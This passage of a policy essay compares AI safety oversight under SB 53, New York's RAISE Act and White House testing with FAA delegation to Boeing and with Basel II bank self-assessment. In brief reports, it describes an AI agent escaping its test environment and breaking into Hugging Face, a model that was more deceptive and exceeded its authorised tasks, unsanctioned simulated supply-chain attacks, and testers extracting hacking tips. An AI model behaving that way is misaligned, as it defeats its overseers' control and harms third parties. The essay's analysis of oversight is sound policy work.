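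The White House arrangement is the main American exception, because there the government sets the threshold. But crossing the threshold only makes a model eligible for government testing, and the order doesn't specify any result that would stop its release. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of gaps if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part. The framework also reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

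### Whether a model has crossed the line

Two developers have publicly faced this question with inconclusive evidence, and both chose the stricter answer.

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its framework required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied the stronger protections, which included tighter security for the model and filters for weapons-related requests.

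OpenAI did something similar in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish, and called the rating a precaution.

The rating led to a dispute about what OpenAI had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework also required safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Such a release would have broken California law, because SB 53 makes a developer's own framework binding. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had judged from indirect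 tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it took the stricter view of the model's hacking ability and the more lenient view of what followed from it. Something similar happened with the Boeing 787's battery, when the FAA wrote a condition and a Boeing employee decided what it meant. But the FAA's engineers could at least say what they had intended, whereas OpenAI had written the rule it was applying.

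A developer has much the same incentive to report a low capability finding as Boeing had to choose a low hazard classification or a bank had to estimate a low probability of default (PD), since a lower finding brings lighter duties. The hazard classification is the closer parallel because a developer's duties change all at once when a model crosses a threshold, whereas a bank saved a little capital with every small cut in its PD. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to understate a model's capabilities when it is close to the threshold, where the evidence is also most likely to be ambiguous.

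The two cases are some evidence that AI developers will not behave as the German banks did. Under both companies' approaches, doubt counted in favour of the stricter category. Basel II also told banks to add a margin for uncertainty, but the banks set its size privately, loan by loan. A developer makes a single, public threshold decision that critics can examine, as the Midas Project did. A high rating may even help to sell a model by showing how capable it is, whereas a bank does not attract customers by reporting that its borrowers are likely to default.

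Still, the stricter reading was fairly easy for both companies to accept, since each released its model on schedule with extra protections. It would be much harder to accept a finding that forced a developer to cancel a profitable release. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about close calls when a developer resolves them cautiously. If a company decides that a borderline model falls below the threshold, its published summary may not show that the case was close.

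Officials have few ways to overrule such a decision. CAISI may disagree after running its own tests, but it can't act on that. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the penalty covers. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state has a procedure for correcting the developer's finding, whereas the FAA could have corrected Boeing's rating of MCAS.

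### Whether the safeguards are good enough

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to judge whether its protections work. Protections against misuse usually include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using filters to block what gets past that training, and monitoring users. SB 53 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it weighs these protections when deciding whether to release a model. Beyond what the developer publishes, the only evidence the state receives is confidential summaries about models used inside the company.

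Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside audits of AI developers but dropped the requirement. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties and, at release, how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's bill also originally required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

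The federal government has overruled a developer's decision to release a model at least once. In June 2026 it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials can evidently stop a release if they are worried enough, even though their testing arrangements are voluntary.

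But they used a power meant for controlling exports, and no published standard set out in advance what Anthropic's models had to satisfy. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing knew which regulations a corrected design would have to meet. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August asking how it would classify models as national security risks, who would decide, and how a developer could appeal. They argued that unpredictable restrictions might push customers towards Chinese models.

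Campus Technology points out that the government also has quieter forms of pressure, such as its buying power and research funding. A developer that wants federal contracts may feel unable to refuse a voluntary test. This gives officials some influence, but it works best on companies that want the government's business.

### When a changed model needs new tests

Developers keep altering their models after release by training them further, giving them new tools and changing the filters around them. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The developer decides when a modification is large enough to count, and its framework must explain how. New York's law has the same rule.

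An AI developer that considers a change minor does not have to give the state a new report on it. This is looser than aviation's changed-product rule, under which the FAA can overrule a manufacturer that considers its changes minor.

Boeing's experience with MCAS suggests how this could go wrong. The company made the software much stronger but kept the old hazard rating. An AI company could make the same mistake if it trained a model further to work longer without help but kept relying on tests of the earlier version. Small changes also accumulate faster in AI. The MAX was the 12th derivative of a 1967 aircraft, whereas OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 in five months of 2026.

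SB 53 does keep developers from escaping the law by training a model in stages. A model is covered if its training used enough computing power, and the total includes any later training that builds on an earlier model. But the law does not specify whether weakening a filter counts as modifying the model, although a weaker filter could give users access to abilities that the original tests found and the original safeguards blocked.

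The White House has accepted a related limit on its own arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and asked to be allowed to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. Politico's reporting suggests that the administration agreed not to interfere with this during development. The request is reasonable, since officials could not review every experimental version, but granting it means that the companies will decide which versions are experiments.

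### What the developer has to report

In California a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model, so officials may learn the test results on the same day as the public, when it is too late to object. The report summarizes the tests and their results. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years. By contrast, an FAA specialist can ask Boeing for the underlying data before an aircraft is certified.

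A company needs no transparency report for models it uses only internally. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule.

Internal models can do harm too. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models.

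SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York will give them 72 hours. Both laws define the term narrowly. A break-in that injures nobody and falls short of the law's catastrophic scale counts only if the model used deception to get round its developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The developer is in the best position to know whether these conditions are met, and is often the only one who can know.

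California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026. He alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If Bonta wins, the consequences could go well beyond a $1 million penalty, but suing after the harm is done is a poor substitute for being able to question the tests beforehand.

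### No agreed pass mark

Boeing and the banks influenced their own regulation by supplying facts and estimates, but they did not choose the standard those estimates had to meet. The table compares who decides what in each field, and for AI it uses American arrangements.

| Decision | Airliner design | Corporate loan under Basel II | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | FAA: about 1 catastrophic failure in 10^9 flight hours | Basel Committee: losses beyond capital in 1 year out of 1,000 | Developer, in its framework |
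| How risky this product is | Manufacturer proposes a hazard classification, which the FAA can reject | Bank estimates PD with a model its supervisor has approved | Developer, with some outside testing |
| What a given level of risk requires | FAA's design rules | Basel Committee's formula | Developer, in its framework |
| Whether to refuse in advance | FAA can withhold the certificate | Supervisor can withhold approval of the model | No official has a standing power to refuse |

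An aviation official who doubts a manufacturer's hazard classification can work out what a higher one would require, and a bank supervisor can recalculate a capital requirement with a different probability of default. CAISI's testers can't do the same. They may find that a model completes more hacking tasks than its developer reported, but there is no agreed way to turn a score on such tasks into a probability of serious harm, or to decide which score is too high. The Basel Committee dealt with its doubts about banks' trading models by multiplying their results by three, which worked because the results were already amounts of money.

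The incentive to report low risk is likely to work differently for AI developers than for banks, because developers also choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards. A bank's most direct way to lower its capital requirement for a given loan was to lower its risk estimates, so economists knew where to look. A developer can test honestly and set a higher threshold, or keep the threshold and promise lighter safeguards for models that cross it. Its capability findings could then be accurate while its protection was weak, and an inspector who checked only the findings would miss the problem.

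Making frameworks legally binding has a similar weakness. SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their promises but not for promising too little, so a company that commits to specific, demanding tests takes on more legal risk than one that writes in generalities. To counter this, New York's law requires developers to describe their approach "in detail".

There is a serious case for waiting before fixing a standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in methods that don't work, while delay leaves the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules later, with companies designing their own risk management and government bodies verifying their claims. The American Enterprise Institute also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes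 too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Basel I supports this view to some extent, because its simple risk weights were easy to check but encouraged banks to keep their riskiest loans.

However, verification in California mostly means checking a developer against its own framework, so the state can establish that a company kept its word without establishing that its model is safe. New York may be able to go further, because its law creates an office with the power to write rules. Developers will pay for the office, which sits inside the department that already supervises the state's banks. The rules that the law specifically mentions concern reporting and publication, though, not how capable a model may be or how well its safeguards must work.

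A secret federal benchmark is unlikely to fill the gap. Campus Technology accepts that publishing tests of hacking ability could help attackers, but notes that customers won't know which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can look up the rules for the 737 MAX or check a Basel risk weight, but only the government and participating companies will be able to tell whether officials have applied this benchmark consistently.

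## Pressure on the employees who do the testing

Individual employees have to run the tests and report the results, whoever sets the standard for an aircraft or an AI model. Boeing pays the unit members who make findings for the FAA, decides on their promotions and sets the delivery schedule that a refusal would delay. This control can bias findings even if nobody asks for a false one. An engineer who expects a refusal to lead to a long argument and a poor performance review may settle a doubtful case in the company's favour, and an auditor reading the file later would see a judgement call but not the pressure that influenced it.

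### What Boeing's unit members reported

Boeing surveyed its unit members about "undue pressure" in November 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and they appear in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the plane. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both Boeing's technical expert and the FAA's representative. DeFazio and Larsen, two Democratic committee chairs, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

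The survey measured respondents' perceptions, so it doesn't show how many findings were wrong. It may also overstate the problem, since people with a grievance are more likely to answer. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the House that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But that knowledge is little help to someone who thinks reporting is risky.

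Boeing commissioned another survey in spring 2022 from Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor. According to The Spokesman-Review, 71% of just over 1,000 engineers responded, and 24% of them feared retaliation for speaking out. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that concerns appeared to be lessening. The closest comparable figure from 2016 was 29%, so the improvement was small, and the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

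Soltes pointed out that about 20% of employees report such fears at any large multinational. That is a fair defense of Boeing as an employer, but it is less reassuring about delegation. Frightened employees at an ordinary company may fail to pass on a complaint, but those at Boeing were doing the government's inspections.

### How the pressure works

The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, includes an account from Richard Kucera, who led a division of the ODA unit at the jet engine maker GE Aviation. Kucera said he had found 20 to 30 discrepancies in the GE9X, an engine for Boeing's 777X. GE had to resolve them before it could add the engine to the list of products it was allowed to make. He said his supervisor then threatened to dismiss him for endangering the schedule. The supervisor was also the lead administrator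 of the ODA unit, and so was responsible for protecting Kucera's independence.

After the engine passed, GE put Kucera on a "coaching plan" that mentioned possible termination. GE also wanted him to take charge of the inspection plan for another engine, the Catalyst. He would then have been responsible both for getting the Catalyst through its inspections on schedule and for deciding on the FAA's behalf whether it passed. The report relies mainly on Kucera's account, but he gave the committee the coaching plan.

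FAA staff heard similar accounts when they interviewed 32 Boeing employees in 2021. According to the Senate staff, 35% of respondents raised concerns about undue influence. One described meetings in which an expert from the aircraft programme would call his position flawed and tell him he could make the finding without involving the FAA. "This is something I have to stand up to often," he said. This pressure is hard to prohibit because it came as a technical argument, and engineers are supposed to challenge each other's reasoning.

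The problem also came from how Boeing organised the work. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in penalties in two cases involving pressure on its designees at Boeing's South Carolina plant, mostly for setting up the ODA improperly. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle the cases, according to the FAA. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) also linked the unit members' lack of independence to the ODA's structure.

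Moving the work to government employees would not remove the pressure entirely. When the FAA surveyed its staff in late 2019, 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues don't report safety issues. Some described manufacturers going over their heads to FAA leaders. Still, an FAA engineer's pay doesn't depend on the manufacturer's delivery dates.

### The FAA's policy on interference

The 2020 aviation law made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's FAA work, and set fines for individuals who do. In September 2022 an FAA policy extended rules against interference to every ODA holder. The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) renews that policy.

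It defines interference broadly. Giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the FAA work counts, whatever the manager intended, and so does changing someone's pay, duties or location because they raised a concern. Kucera's complaint about the Catalyst would probably qualify. The company must:

- tell the FAA about an allegation within two business days;
- finish investigating within 30 days, unless the FAA grants an extension, and report the result within 15 more;
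- ask every unit member each year, anonymously, about interference that nobody has reported;
- let unit members talk to FAA staff directly, for any purpose.

The company still investigates itself, but in 2023 the FAA added its own team to review cases in which a company concludes that no interference occurred. Withdrawing Boeing's authorization would be awkward because the FAA would have to do the certification work itself or delay the aircraft.

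An expert panel ordered by Congress examined Boeing from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, unions and industry, and conducted more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* credits Boeing with reorganising its ODA unit, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect a unit member's salary and furlough ranking, and some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones. The annual audit of a unit member's FAA work also involved the company supervisor who controlled that person's pay.

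Boeing couldn't give the panel any measurements of whether its reforms were working. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' 2022 annual bonus, which matters because unit members' managers respond to their own incentives too. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

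Enforcement was weak at first. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA had not made Boeing describe allegations in enough detail, and that changes to the review process had delayed decisions. FAA managers had also begun a request to expand Boeing's delegated functions without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way.

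In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, an employee outside the ODA unit pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already decided that the aircraft did not comply. This happened at least a year after the policy took effect, so the policy had not stopped the pressure. But the unit member had made an honest finding, and the FAA learned of the pressure and acted on it. The fall in reported fear by spring 2022 can't be evidence that the policy worked, because the survey came before the policy.

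Pressure also remained in Boeing's wider workforce. In a May 2024 company survey, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

### A risk manager at HBOS

Basel II relied on banks' risk staff in a similar way by requiring a separate unit to run each bank's rating system, although these staff do not make findings on the government's behalf. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS before the financial crisis, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and had an unhealthy sales culture. He said his successor came from sales and had never managed risk.

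HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for his warnings, and pointed to a review by KPMG, its auditor, that had rejected his claims. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *An Accident Waiting to Happen* (2013) that the bank's central risk staff had lower standing than the divisions they were meant to control. The case suggests that a rule requiring an independent risk function achieves little if the chief executive can remove the people who run it. It isn't evidence that anyone distorted a model, because Moore's warnings were about sales and growth.

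### Safety staff at AI developers

Safety staff at AI developers also work for a company that wants to release its product. In some ways they may face more pressure than Boeing's staff, because competing AI models appear every few weeks, while an airliner takes years to develop. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers had less than a week to examine a new model before its planned release. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That could be true, but automation mainly speeds up tests that people have already designed.

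Pay also puts pressure on testers. AI developers pay many employees partly in equity, so a researcher whose findings delay a release may reduce the value of their own shares and their colleagues'. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it. Equity can also encourage caution, since a disaster could make the shares worthless, but this incentive is probably weaker because a disaster is less certain than the delay.

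AI testers also depend on their employer for computing power. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been struggling to get enough computing power. A company can weaken its safety research by limiting these resources, without overruling anyone. A Boeing unit member who lacks a test result can refuse to make the finding, and the aircraft can't be certified without it. An AI safety researcher can block a release in this way only if the developer's own rules require the researcher's approval.

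The largest difference is legal. Because a unit member acts for the FAA, the law can treat a manager's pressure as interference with a public function. AI safety staff act only for their employer, so a manager who overrules them breaks no comparable law, although the company may be liable if the decision violates its published safety framework.

AI staff have some advantages in resisting this pressure. Their skills are scarce, so they can find another job more easily than most aircraft inspectors, and many chose the work because they worry about the technology. Some have also made their concerns known outside their companies. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control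 in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

This is evidence of disagreement, not of managers suppressing results, and neither company had released the models in question. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies respond by using such models only internally, testers may instead face pressure over decisions about internal use, which outsiders are less likely to hear about.

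Internal tests have also stopped an OpenAI release. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. This is stronger evidence of independence than OpenAI's cautious rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, which did not delay that model.

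However, the delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so safety and sales staff shared some reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that customers love and only the safety team considers dangerous.

### Whom the law protects

The 2020 aviation law extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate them with back pay. The protection covers reports of suspected violations of any FAA safety rule, so the worker does not have to show that a crash was likely.

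California's SB 53 protects a narrower group of employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors or an engineer on another team who notices a problem, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect employees who report lawbreaking. Covered employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

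SB 53 is stronger in some respects. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. Employees can sue over retaliation, and if they show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

But a whistleblower needs something definite to report. Kucera could point to specific departures from an approved design. An AI tester who thinks a week was too short for a proper evaluation may have no broken rule to cite, unless the developer's framework promised longer. SB 53 also protects employees after they speak up, whereas the aviation law prohibits the pressure itself. SB 53 would not prohibit an AI developer from making the same person responsible for getting a model released on time and for judging whether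 it was safe.

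## Whether the government can still check the work

A Boeing engineer who gives in to a manager's pressure does less harm if someone at the FAA knows enough to notice the mistake. Critics of delegation argue that it gradually leaves regulators without such people. They say a regulator delegates checking because the company understands the technology better. The regulator's staff then stop doing the work that would have taught them the technology, and as they fall behind, the regulator has to delegate even more.

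### Forty-seven people and Boeing

The FAA office that oversees Boeing had 47 employees, according to a 2021 Inspector General audit reported in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021). Boeing's ODA unit had 1,399 members in January 2020, or about 30 for each FAA employee in that office. The ratio overstates the gap somewhat, because unit members also had ordinary jobs at Boeing and other FAA staff worked on its aircraft too. But the 110,000 staff hours the FAA says it spent on the 737 MAX are not reassuring either, since they equal about a dozen people working full-time over the five-year project.

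The Department of Transportation OIG found that FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to both certify aircraft and supervise Boeing's certification unit. It doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. It also confirmed cases in which a Boeing engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

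The FAA did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, probably more because it lacked information than because it lacked skill. An FAA engineer could easily have seen the danger in software that pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, but key certification engineers had not heard how much stronger Boeing had made it. Even a regulator as expert as the company can miss a change that nobody reports to it.

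### Did delegation make the FAA less expert?

Downer documented a sharp rise in designees per FAA certification employee between 1980 and 1992. This shows that the FAA was delegating more, but not that its engineers knew less.

The Boeing 747-400 is a better test. The FAA branches responsible for its advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans, while those in less innovative fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. This supports the claim that a knowledge gap leads to delegation. But the gap was widest where the technology was newest, so the FAA's engineers may have fallen behind because computers had transformed the cockpit, regardless of who did the testing.

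Some evidence suggests that delegation also changed what FAA engineers learned. A 2004 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the training records of 90 certification engineers. It found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had instead taken courses in subjects such as leadership and human relations, which makes sense if their job is to supervise other people's findings.

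The FAA tried to rebuild its own expertise by employing specialists in fields such as advanced materials and avionics. It identified 23 areas where it needed guidance, but authorised only 11 positions and filled eight.

None of this shows that FAA engineers would have kept up if they had done more of the testing themselves. They caught the problem with the 787's fuel pumps by taking part directly, but the FAA also retained review of the MAX's flight controls for several years and missed the problem with MCAS. Delegation may have eroded the agency's skills, but the pace of new technology probably explains more of the gap.

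### Judging people instead of machines

Downer doubts that any regulator could close this gap, which is why his *Trust and technology* (2010) describes the FAA as judging people instead of machines.

The engineers with the hands-on knowledge to assess an aircraft system work for the manufacturer, so the public has reason to doubt their word. The FAA is independent but lacks that knowledge, so it vouches for the engineers. Downer calls this second-order regulation.

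FAA staff can judge an engineer without being able to do the engineer's job. They need to know enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who design aircraft. Over years of such conversations, they hear who is careful, which engineers their colleagues respect, and which designs worry people. Regulators in other industries do something similar. An oil regulator told an interviewer in 1995 that his side would ask a contractor to consult them before changing key staff.

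If Downer is right, the loss of technical skill matters less than critics fear, because the FAA never needed to match Boeing's engineers. It did need to know them well enough to judge whom to trust, and that became harder once Boeing chose its own unit members. The FAA could have lost much of that ability even if it had kept all its technical skill.

Relying on insiders also means accepting their view of what matters. Some safety campaigners want smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, which could help passengers survive a crash. Airlines dislike the cost, and Downer points out that the FAA defines a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, which makes it hard for the agency to argue for such changes.

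### The FAA's defence

The FAA and its predecessors have relied on designees since the 1920s, and the Department of Transportation OIG credited the agency with an "excellent safety record" even in its critical 2021 audit. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the designee system was "not only appropriate but indispensable".

Several official reviews also argued that manufacturers share regulators' interest in safety because crashes are bad for business. A string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s gave McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 a reputation for unreliability. Airlines cancelled options to buy it, few bought its successor, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer's future may also depend on getting a new design to market, and if self-interest were enough to ensure safety, certification would be unnecessary.

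Another defence is that delegation frees government staff for riskier work. When the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates in September 2025, it said this would put more of its inspectors on the production line, where they could watch critical stages of assembly and check that mechanics were following the approved design. That is a sensible trade, because inspectors can see things during assembly that can't be seen in the finished aircraft.

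The evidence is ambiguous on whether freeing FAA inspectors from issuing certificates improves oversight. In October 2024, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. At the time, the FAA was issuing all the certificates for new 737 MAXs and 787s itself, which fits its argument that the task kept inspectors away from more useful work. But if the processes themselves were poor, extra inspectors would not fix them.

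The safety record is good evidence that delegation can work in aviation, but weaker evidence that it can work elsewhere. In a later paper, Downer argues that the calculations regulators use to predict a new airliner's reliability work in practice even though they can't in principle. He attributes this to ways of managing reliability that are highly specific to aviation, and warns against taking them as reassurance about nuclear power. AI models have no comparable record of service.

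### More bank supervisors, harder sums

Checking banks became harder even though governments hired far more people to supervise them. According to *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England, the UK had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 and one for every 300 by 2011. These figures cover every kind of financial regulator, so they don't show how many could assess a bank's statistical model. But they make it hard to blame the problem on a shortage of staff alone.

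Over about the same period, the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital requirement rose from single figures to several million. One reason is that a value-at-risk (VaR) model has to estimate how much each risk factor, such as an exchange rate or a share price, varies and how it moves with every other factor. A model with n factors needs n(n + 1)/2 estimates, or about 4.5 million for 3,000 factors. Banks might base these estimates on less than five years of data. Nobody can check so many numbers one by one, and Haldane and Madouros say this level of detail makes it almost impossible to account for differences between banks.

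They also argue that complex rules can fail even if everyone is honest. A model with many parameters and little data will fit chance patterns in that data, and so predict badly. The dog in their title catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. They think regulators should look for similarly simple rules.

To test this, they examined about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. The banks' official capital ratios, which used risk weights, did not differ significantly between those that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, a much simpler measure that divides capital by total assets without risk weights, did differ significantly. It had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average at the banks that failed.

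But among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex measures may work better for simpler banks, or that an existing American limit on leverage had pushed banks towards riskier assets.

Complexity may not be the whole explanation for the large banks either. Some of them were probably understating their risks, as the German and American loan data suggest, and that would also have made their official ratios less informative. But complexity makes understatement harder to catch, particularly for supervisors with hundreds of models to examine.

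Other Bank of England staff have defended complex rules. *The Dog and the Boomerang* (Noss and Murphy, 2017) describes what happened when regulators applied a simple rule to large portfolios of interest-rate derivatives. The rule set capital as a fixed percentage of the contracts' face value, even though many of the contracts offset each other, so it required an enormous amount of capital for fairly safe portfolios. A simple rule that let every gain cancel every loss would be too lenient, because it would miss the risk that, say, two-year and three-year interest rates might move in opposite directions. Regulators replaced the original rule with one that sorted the contracts into three groups by length and allowed only some offsetting between the groups.

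Noss and Murphy make a good case that a rule can be too simple, but the rule they defend was written by regulators, who could recalculate it themselves. Such a rule is much easier to check than a model with millions of estimates that a bank built for its own use.

### AI agencies start behind

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute both date from 2023 and have had to build their expertise from nothing, so they can't have lost it by delegating. The table compares them with the largest developers. The agencies' figures come from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the think tank IFP and the AI Security Institute itself.

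| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | Largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | 100 or more | Thousands |
| Yearly budget | About $15 million | £66 million (about $88 million) | Billions of dollars |
| Pay | About $195,000 at the top of the ordinary federal scale | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | Multimillion-dollar packages for some researchers |
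| Computing | Paid for from its small budget | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | The data centres they use to train models |

In January 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. By IFP's formula, less than $6 million of that would be spent on computing.

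Computing power matters because testers who can't afford to run a model for long enough can miss what it is able to do. The UK institute warned in July that cheaper evaluations risk underestimating models' hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If better models cost more to test properly, the agencies could fall further behind even without delegating anything.

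Still, a small team can find a lot. The UK institute told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

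Haldane and Madouros's worry about complexity applies only partly to AI. Testers can catch a model doing something dangerous without understanding its billions of internal numbers, whereas a bank's error in estimating risk may stay hidden until its borrowers default. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, because testers who find nothing may not have looked hard enough.

Government testers also can't see everything. The New York Times reported that researchers at the AI Security Institute receive no information about how the leading models are trained and created, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but access is voluntary either way, so the companies decide how much to share.

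AI agencies are in some ways well placed to judge people, as the FAA does. The UK institute's chief technology officer and chief scientist have both worked at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. These officials probably have a good idea of who is careful. But governments don't approve the employees who test models for developers, so an official who distrusts a tester can't require the developer to use someone else.

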